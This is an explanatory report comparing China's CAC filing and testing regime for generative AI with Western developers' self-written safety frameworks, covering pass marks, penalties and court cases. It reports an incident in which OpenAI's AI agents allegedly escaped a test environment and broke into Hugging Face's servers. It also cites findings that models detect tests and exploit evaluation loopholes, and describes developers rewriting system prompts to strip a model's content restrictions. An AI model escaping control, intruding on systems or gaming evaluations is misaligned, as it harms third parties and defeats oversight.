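# How China's AI safety standards and Western developers' own safety policies are enforced, and what outsiders can verify

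## What are the two systems, and what would it mean to enforce or verify them?

China and the West have different kinds of safety rules for generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. In China, before offering such a service to the public, a company must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The assessment results are confidential. In the United States and Europe, the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write their own safety policies, judge for themselves whether they have met them, and publish reports on their tests. Since 2026, laws have also applied to some of those policies.

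### China: the regulator, the Measures and the standard

The CAC has offices in the provinces and cities as well as in Beijing. In July 2023, it and six other central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA's English translation, 2023), and it still handles service filings under them. The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China (Article 2), so they don't cover a model that a company is only researching or using internally.

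Much of the text concerns what a service may produce. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out violence, obscenity, false information and content that incites subversion or separatism. They must also guard against discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a category from older Chinese internet rules for services that can spread opinions or bring people together for action. Anyone who takes part in an assessment or inspection must keep the commercial and state secrets they learn confidential (Article 19). Under Article 21, if other laws do not already punish a violation, authorities can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or set a deadline for corrections. They can suspend the service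 if the provider refuses to make the corrections or the case is serious.

In China, filing a generative AI model (*bei'an*) is in practice an approval. The provincial CAC office passes the application up to the national CAC, which publishes a number for each service that gets through. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a formal review before release. An older procedure for certain recommendation algorithms is roughly what the word *bei'an* suggests, with a company only leaving its details with an office. Operators have ten working days after they start a service to file the algorithm. The Guangzhou Municipal Government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, treats the model filing separately and ties it to the launch.

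Registration (*dengji*) is the lighter route. It is handled by a local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and serves companies that build an application on somebody else's filed model, usually by calling it through an online programming interface. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. Registrations more than doubled in those ten months, while filings grew by about two thirds, and local offices now handle a good share of the cases.

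The Measures are too general to test a model against. The testable requirements are in a technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drew up under China's national standards body. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets out 31 types of risk, with requirements for training data, model outputs and safeguards. The "T" in its number means that the standard is recommended, so companies may formally ignore it. However, its introduction (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) describes it as support for filing and registration work, so a company that wants a filing number has little reason to treat it as optional. The drafters include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, alongside universities, the national computer emergency team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public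 Security. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University produced the English edition, and its editors are unsure how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### The West: policies that companies write for themselves

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. A safety framework is a developer's public statement of which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a developer might say it will add protections before release, or hold the model back, if tests show that the model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon.

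*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts of a framework. These include evaluations meant to draw out everything a model can do, and thresholds of dangerous capability that trigger a response, ranging from restricted access to a pause in development. A framework also covers security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own.

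In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments turned this company practice into an international pledge. At their AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state in it the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level, and to be open about how it carried out these commitments. One signatory, Zhipu AI, was Chinese, and others came from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, so "Western" is a loose label for this system. The commitments contained no penalty and gave no body the power to rule on whether a company had kept its word.

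A framework is a developer's promise about future models. The developer reports on a particular model in a system card, which covers what it tested, what it found, which safeguards it added and which risks remain. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with stronger protections because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. The public knows about those tests because the companies reported them. But Bengio and colleagues cite research which found that evaluation reports leave out details, which makes them hard to interpret.

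Legislators have begun to build on these documents. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar duty in New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025. They also describe a European Union code of practice that lets developers show compliance with the EU's AI Act by adopting a framework. In each case, the developer still writes the framework. In their full February report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that most risk management remained voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions turning parts of it into legal requirements.

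### Enforcement and verifiability

A system can have enforcement without verifiability, or the reverse. Enforcement means what follows a breach, which may be an order to correct something, a suspension, a lawsuit or nothing at all. Verifiability means an outsider's ability to tell whether a breach occurred without having to trust the company or the regulator.

China enforces its security assessment in a way that outsiders cannot verify. If a chatbot falls short, the CAC can withhold the filing and keep the product off the market. The public list gives each successful service's name, the company behind it, its region and its number, according to DataGuidance's *China*, a legal news note on the list's first release in April 2024. The technology site ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) reports that a CAC announcement included Apple's AI features for the iPhone, with a filing date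 of 8 July 2026 and Apple phones as their intended use. Readers cannot judge from such an entry how the service did in its assessment. They also cannot distinguish a service that failed from one whose maker never applied, because neither appears on the list.

With the Seoul commitments, by contrast, anyone with a web browser could check whether a company had published a framework by February 2025, but the commitments themselves provided no consequence for a company that hadn't. Nine months after the deadline, Bengio and colleagues listed twelve companies that had published or announced one. Six of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral AI, IBM and Samsung, were not on the list. The count is a minimum ("at least 12") and may have missed a document under another name.

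Some rules can be both enforced and verified. Operators of generative AI applications in China must display the name and number of the filed or registered model they use, either prominently or on the product's details page. A user who finds no number can see the omission without help and report the service under Article 18 of the Interim Measures. The authorities can then order the operator to correct it.

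Other promises can be neither enforced nor verified. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, pledging to assess their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but Zhang and colleagues note that it did not disclose the evaluations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well DeepSeek tested its models, and the voluntary pledge carries no legal penalty if it tested them badly.

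These four cases do not divide neatly by country, which is a reason to compare the systems rule by rule. Enforcement and verifiability also affect each other. If outsiders cannot see breaches, they cannot tell whether a lack of penalties means that companies are complying or that the regulator is letting violations pass. When breaches are visible but unpunished, the only remaining pressure is publicity, which works only on companies that care about their reputation.

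### Four questions to ask of both systems

Four questions help compare the two systems: who writes the rule, who tests compliance, who learns the result, and who imposes a consequence. The table gives initial answers. Its external evaluators are bodies such as METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that does similar work.

| | China's public AI services | Western frontier developers |
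|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | The CAC and other ministries; TC260 for the technical standard, with companies among the drafters | The developer; some laws now oblige it to have a framework |
| Who tests compliance? | The provider, followed by CAC review | The developer, sometimes with external evaluators |
| Who learns the result? | The provider and the authorities; the public sees which services passed | The developer and any evaluator it invites; the public sees what the system card contains |
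| Who imposes a consequence? | The CAC and other authorities | Mainly the developer itself; under newer laws, also governments and courts |

In both systems, companies take part in writing the rules they have to follow. DeepSeek and Alibaba helped draft the standard that their own services have to meet, but they did so in a committee with officials and competitors, and none of them can change the text alone. A Western developer can revise its framework by itself. Companies also run the tests in both systems, but a Chinese provider then has to satisfy an official before launch, while a Western developer, in most cases, has to satisfy its own management.

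### Two limits of the comparison

The two sets of rules mostly address different dangers. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) traces the Chinese standards to the leadership's worry that AI tools will produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Zhang and colleagues conclude, in milder terms, that the Chinese measures mainly address content and security harms. Western frameworks focus on catastrophes, meaning events that could kill dozens of people or more, or do billions of dollars of damage. When a Chinese regulator suspends a chatbot over its political answers, that is evidence of a working enforcement system, but we can infer little from it about whether the regulator would catch a model that could help design a pathogen.

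Zhang and colleagues are fairly hopeful that Chinese regulators can extend their system to severe risks. They argue that pre-release assessment, continuous monitoring and numerical pass marks provide a foundation, and they note that TC260 has already published a non-binding framework that names weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The extension may still be difficult, because dangerous capabilities are much harder to measure than forbidden answers, which an assessor can count in a sample of a chatbot's output. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Chinese regulators would face this problem as much as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

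The other limit is that Western developers are no longer purely self-governed, and the new AI laws are only part of the reason. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The suit alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and the rules against these apply to businesses of any kind. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up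 profits from the practices at issue, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident.

These are allegations, and OpenAI has published more about its own failures than most companies have. But Bonta writes in the complaint that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown, which he blames on the company's lack of transparency and its misrepresentations. If he is right, California has started to enforce the law against a developer without knowing how many breaches there were.

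## What must a Chinese AI service pass before it can launch?

China's main check comes before the public can use a service, whereas California went to court after something had gone wrong. Chinese officials read the provider's report on its own tests and put questions to the model themselves, although only some of these steps appear in the law.

### The procedure, step by step

According to the Guangzhou Municipal Government's guide, a company first notifies its provincial CAC office, which supplies the filing form. The company then assesses its service in-house and assembles the required documents, including the security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Companies that only need registration don't have to submit the assessment report.

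The company also gives officials access to the model through a programming interface and two kinds of test account. One kind includes the filters the provider has added around the model to block forbidden questions and answers, and the other doesn't. With both, officials can see what the model writes by itself and how much the filters catch.

Next, the provincial office reviews the documents and runs a technical test. If the service falls short, the office tells the company what to change, and the company revises its paperwork or adjusts the model and submits again. Once the office is satisfied, it sends the case to the national CAC, which checks the documents again and does its own technical review. The service receives its number if it passes, but has to start the filing again if it fails at this stage.

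In *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide for foreign companies updated in August 2026, Sabio warns that no single public checklist covers every province and that a full filing can take several months. He says a common cause of delay is an assessment report describing a safeguard that is missing or doesn't work in the test account. Sabio writes for AppInChina, which sells help with filings and so gains if the process sounds difficult. Still, his example suggests that officials compare the paperwork with the product. He adds that a company that only writes instructions for somebody else's filed model may be able to register instead, while one that changes the model's weights will probably need a full filing.

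### Which steps the law requires

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires the assessment and the filing. It takes its filing procedure from the older rules for recommendation algorithms, which set the deadline after launch. Read literally, then, the law requires a record of a service that is already running. Article 17 doesn't mention test accounts, questioning by officials or approval before launch.

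Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, used published rules, guidance and registry entries to compare the Chinese system with Britain's register of government algorithms and examine how practice differs from the written rules. They found that companies complete the older algorithm filing online, following a CAC manual that defines the whole process. For large models, companies also go through repeated consultation and testing with the local CAC office, and this offline part has no explicit legal basis. Pi and colleagues still describe launching without a filing number as illegal. A company therefore can't safely skip the offline steps, even though the Measures don't specify what officials may ask or what result is good enough.

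Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the dispute in *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics* and interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many companies merely had to register their assessments with local CAC offices, but Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, found that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. For public chatbots, the interviews and the Guangzhou guide support Sheehan. Some of the confusion probably arises because a public service may need two filings, and the older one is largely a formality. One of the lawyers said that practice had started first and that formal law-making "may follow later."

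### The tests in the national standard

The provider's own assessment follows GB/T 45654-2025, whose Appendix A lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight come under "socialist core values", which covers subversion and separatism but also terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpful answers, apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

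Testing starts with the training data. Before collecting from a website, dataset or supplier, the provider must sample the source and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content showing any of the first 29 risks. After collection, the provider must sample the data again, filter all of it, and check what remains, partly by having people read a sample and partly with keyword lists and classifiers (programs that sort content into categories). Other rules deal with permission. For example, the provider needs consent to train on personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive.

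To test the model's answers, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and refreshes it monthly. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The provider puts a random sample of the questions to the model and counts the answers that show none of the 31 risks. The count uses the model's unfiltered output, so a company can't pass by putting a strict filter on a model that gives unsafe answers. This rule may also be why officials ask for an account without moderation.

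Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The first contains questions that the model must refuse, and the second contains questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender and health. Without the second bank, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all.

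The table lists the standard's numbers alongside those of its predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024).

| Test | Minimum sample, 2025 | Pass mark, 2025 | Difference in TC260-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | No fixed number | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content | None |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | At least 96% clean | 4,000 items in total |
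| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% clean | 10% of the total |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of listed risks | None |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of listed risks | Separate checks by keyword and by classifier, 1,000 questions each |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | None |
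| Questions to answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused | None |

The pass marks did not change between 2024 and 2025, but other parts did. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or help create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for these dangers, which are the kind Western frameworks concentrate on, and the requirements in the 2025 standard omit the passage. They also omit a review of whether the provider can rely on its supply of chips and software. They add inspections for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and rules for models that run on a phone or other device.

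The tests' legal weight also changed. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), the Chinese original of the standard, labels both appendices as informative, meaning they are for reference. In 2024, the list of risks was formally binding within the document, and the test methods were in its main chapters. The 2025 edition keeps the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% mark for answers in the main text, but gives the refusal rates and question bank sizes only in an appendix. On paper, a provider now has more room to argue for a different method. That may make little difference in a provincial office, since Pi and colleagues regard the standard as the de facto benchmark for filing a large model.

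### How much a 90% pass mark proves

Because each check uses a sample of questions, a model can pass or fail by chance. Suppose a model would acceptably answer 89% of all the questions a provider might put in its bank, just below the 90% pass mark. It would still pass a single check of 1,000 questions about 17% of the time. A model with a true rate of 91% would fail about one time in eight.

Repeated attempts raise the weaker model's chance of passing. If it fails a single check 83% of the time, it has about a 40% chance (0.83⁵) of failing all five of five independent checks, and so about a 60% chance of passing at least once. A provider that made five attempts with new questions and reported only the best could easily present an 89% model as a 90% one.

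The standard makes this harder by requiring the model to pass both the human check and the software check. If the two checks were independent and equally accurate, the 89% model would have about a 3% chance of passing both in one attempt, and about a 13% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. Both checks test the same model on questions from the same bank, so they aren't fully independent, and the real odds lie between these figures and the ones for a single check.

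But a model with a true rate of 85% would almost never pass a 1,000-question check by luck, even in five attempts. The choice of questions is a bigger weakness. The minimum numbers for the 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870 in a bank of 2,000. The standard also doesn't set how difficult the questions must be. And because the 90% mark is an average across all the risks, a model can pass while failing one of them completely. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern incitement to subversion, a model could get all 50 wrong, answer the rest properly and score 97.5%.

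### Who asks the questions and who marks the answers

The company controls nearly all of the self-assessment. Under TC260's 2024 document, it could hire an outside assessor or do the work itself. Without an outside assessor, the report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for the assessment's legal side, so that they answered for the results. But employees could still write the questions, run the model and decide which answers were acceptable.

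The 2025 standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is sensible engineering, but the rules for the output test don't require the final questions to be new to the model or limit the number of attempts. A high score may therefore show that the model has learned the test questions. Woo (2025) describes how companies prepare for testing in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, a Wall Street Journal article that Mint reprinted on 25 December 2025. According to Woo's sources, chatbots must pass a 2,000-question ideological test, and specialised agencies have appeared to help companies pass it. The figure matches the minimum size of the question bank. Only some of the 31 risks are ideological, though those may well be the ones that companies worry about most.

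The most detailed press account of officials questioning the models dates from July 2024. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (McMorrow and Hu, 2024), in the Financial Times, reported that the CAC had forced companies including ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI to undergo a review. Officials asked the models a long series of questions, many of them about President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said officials carried out the audit in the company's conference room. The model failed the first time, for reasons that were unclear to the company, and the process took months. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) relayed the Financial Times report for Euronews the same month, so it doesn't count as separate confirmation.

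Bit Wise's interviews indicate that officials test models before launch, and that a company may have to adjust its model several times before the CAC is satisfied. The lawyers gave a similar account. Sources disagreed about who does the testing. Some said the CAC had outsourced it to other agencies, which they did not identify. Some thought provincial offices ran their own tests, and others thought these offices just forwarded the documents to Beijing. Practice may differ between provinces, and it may have changed since the standard took effect in November 2025.

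The sample sizes and pass marks for a company's own assessment are public, so we know roughly what a pass means, but we have to trust the company about the questions and the marking. In the regulator's test, someone outside the company chooses the questions and judges the answers. The company can't quietly repeat that test until it gets a good result, and an official who cares about one subject can keep asking about it, which can reveal failures that an average score could hide. Officials also receive the company's own test questions with the application, so they could put them to the model again to check the reported results.

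The public doesn't know how many questions officials ask, how they mark the answers or what score they accept. Bit Wise found no official information on what officials test, though every insider interviewed expected control of content to come first. Pi and colleagues could not easily observe how regulators verify technical submissions, or whether they have the capacity to do it properly. In 2024, when the total number of filings was still in the low hundreds, one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up. Local governments may also want companies to succeed. Shenzhen, for instance, has offered up to one million yuan for each algorithm a company puts on record, though nobody has shown that such subsidies influence the tests.

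A filing number is therefore fairly good evidence that officials found a chatbot's political answers acceptable. It is much weaker evidence about privacy, copyright or discrimination, which barely come up in accounts of live testing. It also applies to the version officials saw, which may since have changed. The standard requires providers to have a procedure for reassessing a model after an important upgrade, but this assessment, like the first, is in-house. Providers must report changes to their filed information within ten working days.

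## What happens to a Chinese service that fails the assessment or skips it?

A Chinese AI service may fail the official review, launch without a filing, or get a filing number and break the rules later. Failing the review is not an offence. The company usually has to do more work and launch later, though the service may never launch. In the other two situations the authorities can impose penalties, and in a few cases people have gone to prison.

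### Failing before launch

The Interim Measures contain no penalty for submitting a model that fails the assessment. The company revises the model and resubmits it, which took months for the Hangzhou company whose model failed its first official test. While waiting, a company can keep developing the model and using it internally, or register a product built on another company's filed model. The main consequence is delay, in a market where competitors may already have their filing numbers.

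The CAC doesn't publish refusals, so most of what we know about failed reviews comes from anonymous employees and lawyers. Long waits are easier to see from outside, and Apple's is the best known.

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones, tablets and computers, in 2024. Apple needed Alibaba and Baidu as partners in China because the country restricts foreign AI technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). On 15 July 2026 the CAC listed Apple's service as newly approved, along with services from Huawei and Xiaomi, according to The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China*.

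Even then, Apple needed further clearance before it could launch. By mid-October the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had granted the network access permits that let Apple put Alibaba's models on iPhones. In November Shanghai's internet regulator registered the service for tablets and laptops, according to Pakistan Times' *Apple Intelligence Receives Regulatory Clearance for iPads and MacBooks in China* (2026). The service had still not launched on 2 December, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com expects the Chinese version to include photo editing and limited text generation, but not the new AI version of Siri.

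It is unclear how much of this delay the CAC caused. Apple rebuilt the system on Google's Gemini during the wait, according to The Straits Times. It also trained a separate model for China with Alibaba's support, according to a Reuters report relayed by Pakistan Times. Politics may also have affected the timing, since Apple's chief executive visited Beijing with President Trump two months before the approval. None of these reports gives the date of Apple's application or mentions a failed test. The case shows that even a very rich company can wait a long time, but we can't count it as a refusal.

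Apple also briefly switched the features on for some Chinese users in March 2026, four months before the approval, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026). None of these outlets reports a penalty for it.

### The penalties in law

Three articles of the Interim Measures deal with enforcement. Article 19 lets the authorities inspect a service and requires the provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. Under Article 20, if a service offered from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against it, such as blocking access. Article 21 requires the authorities to look for penalties first in other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

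Article 21's own penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service and do not include a fine. A regulator that wants to fine a company for launching without a filing therefore has to rely on another law.

The Cybersecurity Law is the broadest of these other laws, and an amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. The Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026) describes higher fines and a wider reach outside China. Companies that run online services must have an internal security management system (Article 23) and an emergency response plan (Article 27), according to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). These rules apply to an AI provider whether or not it has a filing.

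An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for operators of critical information infrastructure from one million yuan to ten million (about $1.5 million), according to Fang Yu's *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, a commentary on the news site Huanqiu. That category covers networks in fields such as energy, finance and telecommunications whose failure could seriously endanger the country, so it probably excludes most chatbots. Fang adds that the amendment increases the liability of platforms that fail to look for illegal content or to cooperate with regulators. AI companies are more likely to commit these breaches.

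Individual employees can also face penalties. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told state television that responsibility used to stop at the platform, the company or the post, but now extends to the individual (Huanqiu, 2026). He expects this to make security staff more conscientious.

The table lists the measures roughly in order of severity, though a long suspension can cost a company more than a fine.

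| Measure | What it involves | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summons | Officials confront managers and demand changes | Cybersecurity Law, for significant security risks or incidents |
| Rectification order | The company must correct a breach, usually by a deadline | Interim Measures, Article 21; Cybersecurity Law |
| Warning | A formal penalty without a payment | Interim Measures, Article 21; Cybersecurity Law |
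| Removal from app stores | New users can't download the app | Regulators' instructions to the stores |
| Suspension | The service stops | Interim Measures, Article 21, after a refusal or in serious cases |
| Fine | The company pays, with the amount depending on the law and the harm | Cybersecurity Law and other laws |
| Penalty on responsible staff | A manager or employee is personally liable | Cybersecurity Law and other laws |
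| Prosecution | A court can imprison or fine the people responsible | Criminal law |

Officials have considerable choice among these measures. Since 1 August 2025 they have had to follow CAC rules that divide penalties into five tiers: none, reduced, mitigated, ordinary and aggravated. MLex's *China sets new administrative penalty benchmarks for Internet regulators* (2025) explains that local offices can adapt the benchmarks to local conditions within limits set by higher authorities, which inspect their work and review their cases. According to a summary on Huanqiu, officials must punish a breach more heavily if it seriously endangers content, network or data security, or seriously violates the rules protecting minors.

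According to Huanqiu, a new Article 73 of the Cybersecurity Law confirms that the general rules allowing lighter penalties, or none, apply to breaches of that law. The same breach can therefore lead to a fine or to advice, depending on the harm and how the company responds.

### Operating without a filing

Lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners warn in *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) that the CAC may sweep for unfiled public services and take them down, particularly if they have many users or produce illegal content. This implies that a small service with inoffensive output might operate for some time before anyone acts. The lawyers also say that the CAC tends to review products more cautiously if they rely on foreign software services or infrastructure, which lie outside Chinese jurisdiction.

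Shanghai provides the clearest local example of penalties under the Interim Measures. In November 2025 the city's internet regulator reported the results of a drive against AI abuse, which the law firm Bird & Bird summarises in its *China TMT* newsletter. Officials rechecked 26 generative AI websites that they had previously told to take down certain functions, and penalised three that had refused to make corrections. These were the Shanghai regulator's first penalties under the Interim Measures, which had taken effect more than two years earlier.

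The regulator treated another five websites much more leniently. Their problems included skipping the security assessment and offering to ghostwrite academic papers. Officials imposed no penalty because these were first offences, but they told the websites to remove the functions concerned and gave them guidance on filing.

Bird & Bird don't name the websites or say what the three penalties were or whether those sites lacked a filing. So the documented response to a missing assessment was a takedown and some help with the paperwork, while the penalties went to operators that had ignored an earlier order. This suggests that the Shanghai office cares more about getting services to file than about punishing them for not having filed, though eight websites are a small sample.

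An unfiled service can face much worse consequences if it also breaks criminal law, as the AlienChat case shows. The app let users chat with AI companions that they or other users had created. It launched in June 2023, two months before the Interim Measures took effect, and stayed online until police arrested two of its makers in April 2024. According to court documents, it used a foreign language model and operated without the required security assessment or registration (*В Китае впервые рассматривается уголовное дело в отношении ИИ-сервиса за непристойный контент*, on the Ukrainian legal site Sud.ua, citing the South China Morning Post).

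The criminal charges concerned pornography. El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026) reports that users had complained that some characters spoiled the experience and that the system often steered conversations towards explicit sex, sometimes with violence or domination. By then the app had 116,000 registered users. About 24,000 of them paid, and the makers had collected 3.63 million yuan (about $530,000) in membership fees. The police randomly sampled 150 paying users and examined 12,495 pieces of their chats. They classified 3,618 pieces (29%) as obscene, from 141 of the 150 users.

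In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai sentenced one defendant to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. Much of the case concerned the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. The court found that the defendants had rewritten it to get past the model's restrictions on sexual content. Their lawyers argued that the defendants only wanted the characters to seem more human and lively, and that the chats were private exchanges that users helped create. The court replied that the defendants had designed and tuned the app to keep producing obscene content, and that its output was highly controllable and predictable, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判* (2026).

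The lawyers had more success arguing about distribution. Chinese law distinguishes between producing obscene material for profit and disseminating it, and the police, prosecutors and judges disagreed about which applied. ITHome's *国内首起 AI 开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (2026) describes how the alleged offence changed for one defendant. The police detained him for production. Prosecutors approved his arrest for production and dissemination, and for illegal use of an information network, but then charged him only with dissemination. The district court convicted him only of production, because it accepted that chats that didn't circulate weren't dissemination in the usual sense.

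Both men appealed. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the case in January and May 2026 and gave its final judgment on 3 December. It convicted them of producing and disseminating obscene material for profit and left the sentences unchanged, according to the Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026).

China has also jailed people for running a service on an overseas platform. Six people in Zhejiang province launched an AI sex-chat and image service on one in January 2025 and took payment partly in cryptocurrency. It earned about $24,000 before the police caught them. A court in the city of Yuyao sentenced them to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed, according to Global Times' *Six jailed in China for using AI 'jailbreak' restrictions*. The shortest term is twice the shorter one in the AlienChat case,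 although this service earned far less.

In both cases, the developers had deliberately removed a model's restrictions and charged for the result. Their situation differs from that of a company whose filter occasionally lets something through, or one that merely forgot to file. Neither case shows how a court would treat an unfiled chatbot that gives harmless answers.

### Breaking the rules after launch

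A filing doesn't protect a company if its service later breaks the rules. In the second quarter of 2025, the internet regulator in Guangdong province removed an AI app that had generated vulgar and indecent text and audio. Officials inspected the company on site and found that its content review system was inadequate. The company also lacked a proper security management system and an emergency response plan, which the Cybersecurity Law requires. The operator received a warning. MLex's *China's Guangdong province pulls AI app, tightens Internet enforcement in Q2* (2025) mentions no fine and doesn't say whether the app had a filing, but these faults would have been breaches either way.

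Guangdong's figures for the same quarter, which cover online platforms of every kind, show roughly how often officials use each measure. The authorities summoned 87 platforms, issued 19 warnings, fined 12 operators, removed 42 apps from stores and shut down 27 websites. One company can appear under several headings, so we can't add the numbers up, but app removals were more than three times as common as fines.

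Regulators often combine several measures. In November 2025 the CAC acted against a group of apps that had failed to label AI-generated content, either visibly or in the file's metadata. According to Bird & Bird, it summoned the operators, set deadlines for corrections and removed apps from stores.

Regulators do issue fines, but one documented example involves personal data and has little to do with the quality of AI answers. A Beijing company's app recorded which other apps people installed and deleted, even when they weren't using the app. It also asked for unnecessary access to their storage when they used functions such as uploading an AI avatar. Regulators ordered the company to correct this, and also warned and fined it, according to Jin Xin (2026), in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*. The article doesn't give the amount of the fine.

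### App stores as enforcers

Regulators can't watch every AI app in China, so they rely on app stores for some of the enforcement. Pi and colleagues found that some stores, following official instructions, have removed apps that didn't comply and now ask for an algorithm registration number before they list a new one. A store can check the number against the CAC's published lists. If an app has no number, the store doesn't list it, and officials don't have to open a case.

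Stores also remove apps they have already listed. During the 2025 drive in Shanghai, the regulator had local app stores remove 54 apps that used generative AI in violation of the rules. That was seven times the number of websites it penalised or let off with guidance.

The duty has since grown, and Yin and colleagues write that app stores must now verify compliance before listing services. They mention this alongside new rules for AI companions, which also require a CAC security assessment once a service reaches certain thresholds, such as one million registered users. AlienChat never came close to that figure, so a check by a store might have been more likely to stop it early.

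However, the number Pi and colleagues mention comes from the older, easier algorithm filing, so a store that asks only for this number doesn't learn whether officials have tested the model. Stores also have no control over websites, where Shanghai found the operators that refused to cooperate.

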